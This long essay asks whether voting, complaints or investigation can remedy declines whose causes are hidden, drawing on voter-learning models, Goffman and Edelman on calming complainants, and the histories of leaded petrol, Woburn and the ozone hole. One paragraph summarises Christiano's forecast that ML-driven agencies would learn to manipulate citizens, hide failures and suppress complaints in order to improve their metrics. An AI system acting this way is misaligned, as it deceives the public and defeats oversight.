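Eliaz and colleagues illustrated this in 2022 by assigning each group a level of enthusiasm. The low-tax party's supporters had a level of 3 when facing low taxes, while the big government party's supporters had a level of 2 when facing low taxes and 1 when facing high taxes. With these numbers, each of the three stories prevails a third of the time in the long run. Everyone wants working services, but taxes are high enough for services to work only a third of the time.

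This is a problem for the view that voters need only judge results. A voter who prefers the party that governed in better times, without asking what it did, is following the reasoning of the tribal story. The party can then win votes on a reputation it earned with a policy it has since dropped. Voters who judge by results do eventually turn against it, but only after another period of poor services.

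With more than two groups, tribal stories turn into scapegoating. Suppose one coalition rarely taxes wealth, so inequality tends to rise when it governs. A rival can promise to reduce inequality by keeping that coalition out of power, while also refusing to tax wealth. The rival may exclude groups that would gladly have supported its policy. It loses their votes, but its remaining supporters become more confident that things will improve, because things did go better in the past when those groups were out of power.

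Eliaz and colleagues assume which policy works. Low taxes are the mistake in their example about services, and a dovish policy is the mistake in their example about national security, so the argument does not favour the left or the right. False stories cannot take over completely, because they depend on good results that the effective policy produced. The model covers rallies and petitions as well as votes, but not protest by people who oppose a policy without supporting an alternative, so it leaves out much of the anger of people who know only that something has gone wrong.

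### When the outsiders have the better explanation

Someone in each of these models has the right answer, but perhaps nobody in the town does. Levy and colleagues' complex voters learn the true effects of both policies, Spiegler's policymakers know what their reforms will do, and one party in the coalition model can tell the true story.

Levy and colleagues show that their result does not require complex voters to be right, only that simple voters consider some but not all of the relevant causes that complex voters consider. Suppose clinic waits depend on staffing, housing for doctors and the health authority's funding formula. If one party talks only about staffing and the other about staffing and housing, they will still alternate in office, and neither will change the formula. The second party can fairly accuse the first of oversimplifying, but it also misses a major cause.

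If a new populist party campaigns on the formula but also takes staffing and housing seriously, it has the fuller explanation, and the established parties' voters have the simpler one. If it ignores housing, each side recognises a cause that the other leaves out. Levy and colleagues find that one side may then eventually drop the cause that only it had recognised, but they cannot show that beliefs will settle at all. When the two sides have no causes in common, one of them may hold power indefinitely.

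In the model, hostility to elites and extreme demands are therefore not evidence that voters are misdirected. Simple voters in the crime example are wrong to spend everything on policing because youth services also work. If youth services had no effect, spending everything on policing would be the best policy, and a government that divided its budget would waste money.

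## The view that institutions can quiet complaints without changing course

A misled electorate can at least remove a government. According to the third position, pressure may not achieve even that, because an institution's staff can receive and calm grievances without changing what causes them. This is called *complaint absorption*.

The sociologist Erving Goffman based his account of how institutions quiet complaints on the practices of confidence tricksters. They call a victim a mark, and a mark who has just lost his money may go to the police. One of the gang therefore sometimes stays behind to console him and persuade him to go home quietly. In *On Cooling the Mark Out*, Goffman (1952) described restaurant hostesses and the complaint departments of large stores as doing the same job. These businesses have more reason to placate people than tricksters do, because tricksters can leave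 town.

Goffman thought the lost money explained only part of the mark's anger. The mark had believed he was shrewd and now has to see himself as a fool, so the consoler offers him a more bearable view of himself. A customer may likewise feel insulted by bad service, and a manager who listens respectfully can make up for the insult without improving the service. Goffman also thought that those whose job is to console people avoid guilt by telling themselves that complaints come from bad temper rather than injury. Staff who believe this are unlikely to use complaints to find out what is going wrong.

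### Five numbers behind a complaint

Felstiner and colleagues divided the path to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. If a certain share of people drops out at each step, the number of complaints is

complaints = *N* × *h* × *n* × *b* × *c*

where *N* is the number of people an institution serves, *h* the share it harms, *n* the share of those who notice the harm, *b* the share of those who then blame the institution, and *c* the share of those who go on to complain.

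Suppose the health authority serves 1,000,000 people and long waits harm 100,000 of them. Half of those harmed (50,000) notice, 40% of those who notice (20,000) blame the authority, and a quarter of those who blame it (5,000) complain. If the authority hires enough doctors to halve the number of people harmed, complaints fall to 2,500. If it instead halves the share of people who blame it, complaints also fall to 2,500, but waits still harm 100,000 people. A minister who sees only the complaints cannot tell which has happened, and managers who answer to that minister have a reason to choose whichever is cheaper.

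An institution can reduce blame more easily when nobody can trace the cause of a decline. When an authority closes a ward, everyone knows who did it, and its press office would have to persuade people to doubt what they saw. If the cause is unknown, the press office only has to offer another plausible explanation, such as interest rates or a national shortage of doctors. The explanation may be partly true, the staff who give it may believe it, and few patients could refute it.

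Lowering blame also lets an authority do more harm without receiving more complaints. If it halves *b* and then lets waits harm twice as many people, it will still receive 5,000 complaints. Real improvement can also look like failure if complaining becomes easier. If the authority halves the harm but introduces a simple complaint form that raises *c* from 25% to 75%, it will receive 7,500 complaints.

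The formula treats its five numbers as independent, although people notice severe harm more readily than mild harm, and it leaves out complaints from people who have suffered no harm. It may also overstate how easily blame can be shifted. Hood, Jennings and Copeland, in *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, define blame as a combination of perceived avoidable harm and perceived responsibility, so an official can deny the problem, which lowers *n*, or deny responsibility, which lowers *b*. They studied 106 responses by four heads of government to scandals over their own conduct, including Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. Only personal statements had a systematic effect on the amount of blame in the next day's press. But everyone knew whose conduct was in question in those scandals, and a politician accused of taking money can offer far fewer other explanations than a health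 authority with long waits.

### Reassuring the public

The political scientist Murray Edelman applied a similar idea to whole electorates. *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) distinguishes people's interest in resources from their interest in symbols, meaning signs that somebody has a threat under control. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), Edelman argued that small, organised groups tend to get the resources, while large, unorganised groups tend to get the symbols. Econlib's *a must read* (2010), a post by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes Edelman's view that laws on banking and public utilities can let organised groups take more than they could without them, which is the case where lower blame leaves room for more harm.

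In *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, Edelman (1973) expected massive protests and demands for public ownership if private gas and electricity companies raised their prices whenever they liked. When a state commission approves the same increases, few people protest. Politicians need not be lying about such commissions, and Edelman thought the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them. On his account, reassurance works when people are anxious about something and cannot easily judge whether a policy is helping. Hardly any customer, for example, knows what electricity would cost without the commission.

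He also saw where reassurance stops working. Residents of a slum who want a traffic light know whether they have one. New civil rights laws reassured affluent liberals, while Black Americans in the cities judged progress by what happened to them every day. So an announcement that the authority is tackling waits should calm people who rarely need the clinic more than it calms patients in the queue. But those patients learn from experience only how long the wait is. They are as unsure as anyone why it is that long, so reassurance about who is to blame could still work on them.

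Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a harsher version, in which nobody has to believe in the symbols or plan the deception. Law enforcement agencies try to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. Christiano expects that they will eventually do both by creating a false sense of security, hiding information about their failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. The false security and hidden failures lower *n*, because people no longer notice the harm, and suppression lowers *c*. The agencies find these methods by trial and error, keeping whatever improves the figures. This is a forecast about institutions that rely on powerful machine learning, but an office that rewards its managers for low complaint numbers could drift the same way more slowly.

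### Handling complaints one at a time

Most techniques for absorbing complaints are ordinary and look harmless. Perhaps the simplest is delay, which Goffman called stalling. He described operators who avoid the mark or let him hope that the loss has not happened. Meanwhile, the mark's anger has no target, and he gets used to the loss before he is sure of it. A patient who waits two months for a reply to her complaint may have been treated or given up by then.

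Institutions can also quiet complaints by keeping complainants apart. Each patient who writes to the authority gets a private answer and does not learn how many others have written. Shame can also keep people apart, since the victims of tricksters often stay silent to hide that they were fooled. Goffman noted that associations defending minority groups sometimes encouraged a mark to refuse consolation and complain formally, because a test case could serve the group better than one pacified member.

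An apology or a small payment can end a complaint without fixing its cause. A Working Library describes a hotel company that has cut its cleaning staff to improve its accounts. When a guest finds his room not ready, he cannot reach the executive who made the cuts. The clerk offers him a voucher but cannot rehire the cleaners.

Institutions can discourage complaints by referring people to a higher level, which takes them more time and effort. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a firm whose first-level agents can offer only limited redress, so customers who want more must take their claim to a manager. Some decide it isn't worth the trouble, and the firm can make more profit as a result. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an account of this research for general readers, describes an Indian call centre for a seller of language courses. Its first-level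 agents could not give refunds, and told anyone who insisted to ring the American headquarters during business hours. Women, African Americans and Latinos may find it harder to pursue a complaint and so end up with less redress.

That customer at least reaches someone who can pay, but in the town, each office refers residents to another, and they never reach anyone who can shorten the wait. When nobody can identify the cause of a problem, offices send people in circles like this even if nobody planned it.

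Institutions can also invite people to discuss a decision that others will make. Edelman (1975), in *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance*, argued that this makes participants less willing to resist the outcome and outsiders less likely to see the participants as badly treated. In the United States, the poor won "maximum feasible participation" in local anti-poverty agencies, but he thought they gained hardly any political influence. German laws gave workers' representatives a part in managing companies, and the representatives became more sensitive to the managers' financial problems. Edelman conceded that discussion also shows authorities how much people will put up with and gives them suggestions they may adopt, and that calling the resulting changes marginal is a value judgement. He dismissed a hard-fought 8% rise in welfare benefits, for example, though a family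 on welfare might consider it important.

Finally, officials can redefine the problem as personal. Edelman's example is a welfare office that requires poor people to accept counselling on budgeting and raising children. The counselling implies that their poverty is their own fault, and many come to believe it. In the town, the warehouse might respond to complaints about lost shifts with a workshop on writing job applications. Some workers would probably find it useful, which makes it harder to see that it also moves the blame onto them.

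### Consolation, returning anger and exposure

Calming people can be a service to them. Goffman's consolers include doctors and priests who attend the dying, and nobody would call their work a cover-up. If the authority cannot find more doctors for two years, a truthful explanation and a sympathetic hearing can still help people. But when the cause is unknown, nobody can tell whether the harm is avoidable, and the people offering consolation have an interest in believing that it isn't.

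Blame can also fall for reasons other than absorption. The clinic's manager does not set her own budget, so patients who stop blaming her have learned something true. Dukes and Zhu point out that firms also use tiers of agents to screen out false claims. Sometimes less blame helps to find a cause. An essay on the blog 250bpm recounts a 1991 collision at Los Angeles airport that killed 35 people after a controller cleared a jet to land on an occupied runway. She told her supervisor what she believed had happened, and nobody punished her. Her candour helped investigators look beyond her mistake to broken radar and the extra duties that distracted controllers. They protected her from blame in order to examine the system she worked in, whereas an institution that absorbs complaints prevents that examination.

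A second reply is that suppressed grievances come back. In Goffman's account, people who refuse consolation may appeal to a higher authority, "turn sour" and do the minimum, or set up on their own, as a failed party leader does when he founds a splinter group. Edelman observed that disorder had won the American poor higher benefits and easier access to them, although he thought it succeeded only with broad support. The 250bpm essay goes much further, attributing all of today's popular discontent in the West to systems that leave people with no one to turn to. It offers no data and leaves out other possible causes, such as rents and wages. The more modest claim that suppressed grievances can return is plausible, since a patient whom the clinic has worn down can still vote. By then, however, she may no longer connect her grievance with the clinic, and a politician can direct it at almost any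 target.

Defenders of existing institutions also point out that other people gain by exposing absorption. A rival can take the dissatisfied customers, a lawyer can bring their case to court and a journalist can publish it. This protects customers best when they can go elsewhere, and the town has only one clinic. *Why is customer service so bad?* suggests that firms with few competitors may benefit from alienating angry customers, and notes that United Airlines suffered no noticeable loss of market share in 2017 after a video showed a passenger being violently removed. Publicity may not be enough. According to Edelman, economists and political scientists had published evidence for decades that regulators gave consumers very little protection, yet politicians could still win votes by promising to strengthen those regulators. Exposure is even harder when nobody can identify the cause, because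 a lawyer needs a defendant and a reporter needs something definite to report.

### Telling absorption from remedy

The most direct test is to measure the harm without relying on complaints. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 people would include about 100 harmed by the waits if the authority had only lowered blame, and about 50 if it had halved the harm. Chance would rarely move either figure by more than 20. The researchers should check when each person first sought an appointment and when a doctor saw her, rather than ask whether she is satisfied, because the authority may have been managing her satisfaction. They can then compare the number of complaints with the number of people harmed. There would still be one complaint for every 20 people harmed after a real remedy, but only one for every 40 after absorption.

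A remedy also benefits people who never complained. If a patient complains and gets an earlier appointment while the total number of appointments stays the same, the authority has only moved another patient back.

A health authority could test whether people have been holding back complaints by simplifying the complaint form at half its clinics, chosen at random. If complaints rose sharply at those clinics while waits stayed the same, the earlier low figure had reflected the difficulty of complaining rather than the quality of the service.

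The behaviour of organised interests gives a weaker clue. Kling had argued that Elizabeth Warren's role in a new American consumer finance agency would reassure the public while bankers kept the real resources. A reader asked why financial interests were then fighting her. People seldom spend money opposing a measure that takes nothing from them, but another reader suspected that the opposition was only for show.

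A fall in harm rules out pure absorption, but it does not prove that the authority caused the fall. Waits might have fallen anyway, as they can after a placebo reform. Comparing clinics that changed their practice with similar clinics that did not would help to show whether the change reduced waits. An authority may also be acting on complaints before waits fall, because remedies such as training doctors take years. It can then point to a budget or a rule that it changed in response to complaints. An authority that is still looking for the cause has no such decision to show, but it should be able to show what it has learned from the complaints and what it is doing to find out more.

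## The view that hidden causes can be found in time

The fourth position holds that inquiry can uncover the hidden causes of a decline. For example, a health authority that is still looking for the cause of its waits may eventually find it. Defenders of this view have to show that people find hidden causes before most of the damage has happened.

### Dewey's public and Lippmann's bystanders

The classic statement is *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), by the American philosopher John Dewey. What people do together often affects others who had no part in it. When those others perceive the effects and want to control them, they form what he calls a public, which needs officials to act for it. But railways, factories and world markets had spread such effects so widely that people could no longer tell where they came from. Many consequences were "felt rather than perceived", and people do not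 set up an agency to control something whose origin they do not know.

His example is the American farmer after the First World War. Wartime demand had pushed up food prices, politicians had urged farmers to grow more, and many had taken on mortgages. Then impoverished countries stopped buying and the market shrank, but the farmers still owed their mortgages. They could improvise, but they had no more control over these events than over the weather. He thought even specialists could trace causes only by looking back, while events moved on.

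As a remedy, Dewey proposed that investigators study social conditions continuously and that skilled writers present the findings in the daily press, in a form people would want to read. Experts would find the facts, and the public would judge what those facts meant for its common concerns. He compared the public to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He answered the objection that most people are too ignorant for this by saying that nobody could know how well people would judge until they had the facts.

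He was answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, to whom he acknowledged a large debt. In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) divides people into those who act in an affair and those who watch it. A railway manager has to understand the railway, but a voter can only support or oppose the people who run it. Lippmann wrote that the public arrives "in the middle of the third act" and leaves before the end, having stayed just long enough to pick a hero and a villain.

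Lippmann wanted more investigation, but he expected the results to matter mainly to people with a direct interest, as a railway's accounts matter to bankers, regulators and shippers. He thought everyone else needs simple signs showing which side to back. So the two men differ mostly over who will use knowledge of a cause once somebody has found it. Lippmann also thought people respond to an evil only when it interrupts their habits. This is a greater difficulty for slow declines, because a change like the clinic's slowly growing wait may never interrupt them.

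### From misfortune to responsibility

People can find a cause and still not act on it. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argues that a bad condition becomes a political problem only when people believe that human action causes it and can change it.

She distinguishes four kinds of causal story. In an accidental story, the cause is nature or luck, as with floods and some illness. In an intentional story, someone knowingly did harm, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives the example of companies that put profits ahead of controlling pollution. In an inadvertent story, people act deliberately but do not foresee the harm. In a mechanical story, a machine or an obedient subordinate carries out somebody else's design. People in the town could tell all four kinds. They might put the waits down to bad luck, or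 to officials who did not foresee what their funding formula would do. The warehouse's planning program cut the night shift, perhaps as head office designed it to. Someone will suspect that the authority lengthened the waits on purpose, to drive patients to private clinics.

People who want action on a problem try to show that it is not an accident, while people who might be blamed try to show that it is. *Measles, Media and Memory* traces this shift away from accident in American newspapers. Once there was a vaccine, the papers briefly presented measles as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Journalists later blamed people who did not understand vaccination and officials who cut programmes without realising that disease would spread, and later still people who deliberately spread misinformation.

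Stone's theory explains how a cause gets onto the political agenda, not whether it is the right one. She thought that complex explanations are of little use in politics because they offer no single point of control and nobody to hold responsible. *One Health in the public mind*, on public views of diseases that spread from animals, uses a template in which a villain causes the problem, a victim suffers and a hero must act. A funding formula is hard to cast as the villain in such a story. So a town can find the cause of its trouble and still not fix it, and the histories below show whether people managed to do both.

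### Leaded petrol

In 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that a compound called tetraethyl lead improved engine performance (KPBS, 2021). It soon began to kill the workers who made it. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) counts two deaths in Ohio, four in Delaware and five in New Jersey. The industry blamed the workers for careless habits. These workers had taken in large doses, and it was much harder to find out what small doses would do to everyone else over many years.

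In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, quotes him telling a government hearing the next month that 999 ordinary doctors out of 1,000 would fail to recognise the condition. Sales went ahead, and leaded petrol was in nearly universal use by 1950. Before the 1940s nobody could measure lead in small enough quantities to study such gradual poisoning.

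The harm from lead was also hard to trace because nearly every child was exposed. According to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, 99.8% of the young American children in a survey from 1976 to 1980 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, above the 3.5 at which American officials now intervene. Researchers therefore had hardly any unexposed children to compare with the rest. And the harm to a typical child was small. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that childhood exposure to leaded petrol lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or only two or three points each on average. Parents could not detect a loss that small, so most families had not even "named" the injury, in Felstiner and colleagues' terms.

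Manufacturers did much to keep it that way. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson drafted the first federal health rule on leaded petrol as young officials at the new US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) reports that the industry paid for most research on lead and could restrict what scientists published. A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job. But resistance also came from outside the industry. Many public health scientists feared that a campaign about petrol would draw money and attention away from lead paint, which was also poisoning children. The federal health department opposed the rule.

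Some of the independent evidence came from the geochemist Clair Patterson, who used highly sensitive instruments to document how much lead industry had added to the environment. The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, relied instead on an equation linking lead in the air to lead in blood. Critics pointed out that the data behind the equation did not control for other sources of lead. The agency then published seven questions for scientists to answer. Their answers helped shift its case to the dirt and dust in which children play, which held more lead near busy roads. The revised rule limited total emissions without specifying a safe level of lead in the air. This is close to what Dewey had in mind, since the officials asked in public, learned that part of their causal account was weak, and changed it.

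An environmental group got a court to order the EPA to decide within 30 days, and the agency issued the rule in December 1973. Judges set it aside in January 1975, and the full appeals court restored it in March 1976.

Few members of the public took part in this, which fits Lippmann's view better than Dewey's. But Bridbord and Hanson say the federal government could probably not have acted without the EPA and the Clean Air Act of 1970, which both grew out of the environmental movement of the 1960s. Most people in that movement were not campaigning about petrol additives. Their general dissatisfaction led to investigators getting a job and legal powers, and the investigators then found a particular cause. That supports the first position as much as the fourth.

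The tracing also does not deserve all the credit for removing lead from petrol. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which new American cars needed from 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants, so petrol companies would have had to sell unleaded fuel anyway. Mielke treats this as the reason lead was removed. Bridbord and Hanson reply that the health rule also cut lead from older cars and gave other countries, where cars did not always need converters, a reason to follow. Between the late 1970s and 1999–2002, the share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98%.

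*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found that removing lead from petrol was associated with lower blood lead in every country examined. But in Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 while the lead in petrol stayed the same, perhaps because other sources had declined or laboratories had improved. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, 99 years after the additive went on sale.

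### The Woburn wells

The case of Woburn, Massachusetts, is closer to the town's, because the people who suffered the harm were the first to suspect the cause. The city opened two new wells in the 1960s, and residents complained about the taste and smell of the water. In 1972 doctors diagnosed leukaemia in Anne Anderson's young son. She kept meeting local parents whose children had the disease, and began to suspect that the water was the cause. Few people took her seriously, and officials said the water was safe. Then in May 1979 tests found industrial solvents in the two wells, and the authorities closed them. Anderson and a local minister, Bruce Young, collected reports of cases and plotted them on a map.

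A state investigation confirmed 12 cases of childhood leukaemia between 1969 and 1979, when about 5.3 would have been normal. This excess is not conclusive, because if cases occur independently at the normal rate, about eight in every thousand towns of that size will have 12 or more by chance. Parents in those towns will be just as alarmed, and some will live near a factory.

To get further, researchers had to know which homes had received water from the wells. Statisticians at Harvard worked with hundreds of local volunteers, who telephoned households about their families' health. In 1984 the statisticians reported that children with more access to the water had a higher risk of leukaemia. Critics objected that the volunteers and the families knew the study's purpose. A state study completed in 1997 linked the disease to mothers drinking the water during pregnancy, but it had so few cases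 that the size of the risk remained very uncertain.

Eight families had meanwhile sued companies with property near the wells. In 1986 a jury cleared Beatrice Foods but found that W. R. Grace had contaminated the water. Grace settled before the jury considered whether the solvents had caused leukaemia, so no court ever decided that question. The families received some compensation and had identified a probable cause, but it was never confirmed.

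### The ozone hole

Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol, was also a pioneer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers called this speculative. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but production for other uses continued.

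In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No one had predicted such a large or sudden loss, and some researchers suspected air currents or the sun. Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 resolved the question by measuring chlorine compounds directly, and aircraft found that ozone dropped where those compounds were plentiful. Governments had already signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, in September 1987, and in 1990 they agreed on a full phase-out. CFCs last for decades, so scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s.

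This is a weaker precedent for the fourth position than it appears, because scientists started with a chemical and traced it to a harm that only instruments could detect. The town's residents have to start with the harm and find its cause.

| | Leaded petrol | Woburn | Ozone hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | 1920s | By 1969 | Late 1970s |
| First notice | 1925, as a warning | Early 1970s | 1974, as a prediction; 1985, as a measurement |
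| Accepted attribution | 1970s in the US | 1984–1997, with doubts | 1987–88 |
| Effective remedy | 1976 in the US; 2021 worldwide | Wells closed in 1979 | Treaty in 1987, full phase-out agreed in 1990 |
| Notice to first remedy | 51 years | About 7 years | 13 years |
| Damage | About 824 million IQ points in the US, some of it after 1976 | 12 leukaemia cases, about 5 expected | Ozone loss each spring, probably until the 2060s |

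### What the town would need

Investigators in all these cases were looking for a substance they could measure. Lead in blood is the same thing in Lima as in Toronto, so researchers could compare places and years. The town can measure its waits just as precisely, but waits are the harm rather than its cause. No instrument detects a bad funding formula, and its effects depend on how people react to it, as when managers reorganise, doctors move away and patients give up. Dewey warned that facts about society change as people act on them, so an accurate account of last year's waits may be out of date by the time it appears.

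Officials also acted before the proof was complete. The EPA read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence. The authorities closed Woburn's wells five years before the Harvard study, and governments signed the ozone treaty while the decisive flights were still under way. They could act early because each case involved one thing to remove and a replacement for it, such as unleaded fuel, another water supply or different coolants. If they had been wrong, they would have lost money but done little lasting harm. Substitutes can cause problems too, however, and Angrand and colleagues warn against replacing lead in petrol with benzene or manganese.

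Whether the town can do the same depends on which cause it suspects. Building several hundred houses to attract doctors would be an expensive way to test a guess, but the health authority could try a new funding formula fairly cheaply in a few districts and drop it if waits did not change. Parts of a diffuse decline may therefore be traceable even if the whole is not. But if rents, wages and waits all get worse through thousands of ordinary decisions, as in Young's account of Sandy's housing, there may be no single cause to remove.

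The town could find independent investigators more easily than it could find a substitute for its housing market. University economists could compare its waits with those in towns that have the same funding formula but plenty of cheap housing. If the waits there are equally long, the shortage of houses is probably not the main reason. The economists would need the authority's records, and institutions can withhold those, as the Post Office did in Britain's Horizon affair. AI systems might search such records much faster than people can, but somebody would still have to release the records.

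### The causes that nobody found

Any list of hidden causes that people have traced leaves out those that remain hidden. Suppose 20 harmful practices began in the same year. Investigators trace five of them after 20 years and another five after 60, and never trace the remaining ten. A historian who collects the known cases will find ten, all solved, with an average delay of 40 years. But if one of the 20 practices is chosen at random, the people it harmed had only a one-in-four chance of an explanation within 20 years and an even chance of never getting one.

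The histories above are vulnerable to this problem because writers choose them for how they ended. The history of leaded petrol might easily have ended differently. Bridbord and Hanson recall that hardly anyone at the EPA expected them to succeed, and that the rule would have stalled without the support of one senior budget official. If it had stalled, and car makers had found a converter that tolerated lead, leaded petrol might have stayed off the list for decades more while doing the same harm to children.

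Famous cases can also make inquiry look slower than it usually is, because quick successes, such as health inspectors tracing an outbreak of food poisoning to one restaurant within a week, rarely become famous. The delays of 7, 13 and 51 years show that people sometimes find hidden causes. But the town cannot use them to estimate how long its own search will take, because they leave out both the quickest successes and the complete failures.

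## Does voting out the incumbent help when the cause is unknown?

Half a century passed between the first warnings about leaded petrol and an effective American rule. A town would hold about a dozen council elections while waiting that long for a diagnosis. Defenders of retrospective voting think these elections can help before anyone has found the cause. They assume that voters notice results, remember them and punish somebody who could have affected them. Political scientists have tested these assumptions but still disagree about much of what they found.

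### Whether voters can tell who governs

Growth, inflation and unemployment affect how popular governments are in many democracies, but when researchers compared countries, the effects looked weak and inconsistent. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, explained this by differences in *clarity of responsibility*, or how easily voters can see who is in charge. They found that voters reward or punish a government for the economy when one party plainly governs, but less so when parties share power.

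Clarity can change from one election to the next, for example when a coalition replaces a one-party government. A follow-up article, also called *A cross-national analysis of economic voting*, therefore added shorter-term factors to the measure. Most of this research covers how power is divided within one level of government. *A research note on accountability and institutional clarity* (2022) adds the division between levels, which is the problem in the case of the town's clinic.

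The finding is not secure. *Clarifying Clarity of Responsibility* examined a large pool of elections and found some signs that economic voting differs with clarity of responsibility, but neither institutional rules nor patterns of power significantly changed the overall effect of growth on votes. Studies may disagree partly because some use economic statistics while others ask voters how satisfied they are with the economy, and people's answers depend on which party they like. Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, cites a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, a Republican president, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%.

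Even if Powell and Whitten are right, voters who know who governs may not know what caused the trouble. A party that governs alone may take all the blame for a recession that began abroad. To test whether voters punish incumbents sensibly, researchers have studied harms that no politician caused.

### Sharks and football games

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people off the New Jersey coast. Most scientists believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked. Tourists fled, some resorts were three-quarters empty in high season, and people wrote to Congress to demand federal action, although it was unclear what the government could do. President Woodrow Wilson ran for re-election that November. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels compared the four counties that depended on beach tourism with the rest of New Jersey, allowing for how each county had voted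 in 1912. They estimated that the attacks reduced Wilson's vote share in the beach counties by about 3 percentage points. They called this kind of voting "blind retrospection" because voters punished Wilson for something he could not control.

Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, examined all 97 recorded fatal attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012. In their main estimate, the president's party lost half a point in counties with an attack, which is too little to distinguish from zero. They also repeated the New Jersey comparison of coastal and inland counties nearly 600 times, using presidential elections in states without attacks. The gap was as large as New Jersey's in 32% of these comparisons. It was statistically significant in 27%, although a sound test should give that result only about 5% of the time when there is no real effect.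 Coastal counties often swing differently from inland ones, so New Jersey's gap could easily have appeared without the attacks.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never thought shark attacks in general affect elections. In 1916 the attacks ruined a season's business, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. They suspected that very few of the other attacks met both conditions. They also defended their choice of counties. They left out Essex, for example, because its Democratic boss had worked against Wilson in 1912, which made that year a poor baseline. Including Essex would have made the estimate slightly larger but less precise. They answered the point about the 600 comparisons by saying that other influences on coastal counties do not rule out an influence from sharks.

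That last answer is correct, but it does not make the finding reliable, because if gaps this large turn up in about a third of elections without sharks, nobody can tell from a single gap what caused it. The answer about blame is stronger and matters more for the town. Achen and Bartels think that suffering is unlikely to affect votes unless politicians or other groups turn it into a political problem. In two historical cases where nobody explicitly blamed the incumbents, they found no punishment. On their account, voters who don't know the cause of a decline do not automatically punish whoever is in office. Someone first has to tell them who is to blame, and that person may be wrong.

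Droughts and floods hurt far more people than sharks do. Achen and Bartels found that American voters usually punished the president's party for droughts and floods during the twentieth century, although the effect varied a great deal. When other researchers repeated the analysis, it held up well in some respects and poorly in others.

Football results make a cleaner test than droughts, because a drought might show voters how well a government looks after farmers, while a football result reveals nothing about anyone in office. In 2010 Healy, Malhotra and Mo reported that college football results were correlated with election results. Fowler and Montagnes reasoned that a real effect should be stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county, and when the incumbent is standing again, and that professional football should have a similar effect. According to *Irrelevant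 Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, in the Journal of Politics, none of these predictions held, and Fowler and Montagnes concluded that the original result was probably a fluke.

Matthew Graham and colleagues then added more recent games, and the effect became weaker. In their reply to the critics, *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* (2023), they accept that the evidence is weaker than earlier research suggested but say that Fowler and Montagnes overstate the case. For *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events* (2021), Müller and Kneafsey matched sports results in Ireland with general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942 to 2019, and found that matches did not swing the votes. In The Loop's *Sport and politics do mix, but match results don't swing elections*, they suggest that Irish voters know a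 lot about politics and regularly meet their politicians, so may not need to rely on their mood.

The evidence that voters punish governments for any misfortune is therefore weak. There is better evidence that they punish governments for economic hardship, whoever caused it.

### The elections of the Depression

The Depression hit countries with very different governments at the same time, and in Bartels's account, voters removed whoever was in office. Americans replaced Republicans with Democrats, while the British and the Australians replaced Labour governments with conservatives. Swedes turned from Conservatives to Liberals and then to Social Democrats. In the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, voters brought in socialists. In neighboring Alberta, they replaced a socialist party with a new right-leaning one, founded by a radio preacher to promote a scheme for sharing wealth. When the economy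 later improved in each place, the party then in power went on to dominate politics for a decade or more.

Voters in these countries chose such different policies that they could hardly all have found the right one. Many seem to have credited their new government with a recovery that was coming anyway, as the public does with Spiegler's placebo reforms.

The gold standard, under which countries fixed the value of their currencies in gold, allows a sharper test. In 1931 several of America's trading partners left it. Their currencies fell, which made American goods more expensive there and hurt the American counties that exported to them. The United States left in 1933, which made its exports cheaper again. Herreño, Morales and Pedemonte (2023) compared counties that exported to different countries. They found that votes shifted about as much after the foreign decisions as after the American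 one, and concluded that voters punished and rewarded incumbents regardless of where a shock began.

The United States could have left the gold standard in 1931, as Britain did, so a voter who blamed President Herbert Hoover for her county's lost exports had a point, even if she had never thought about exchange rates. Voting him out also changed the policy, because his successor, Franklin Roosevelt, left the gold standard within two months of taking office. People who argue that public pressure can work without a diagnosis can fairly count this as a success.

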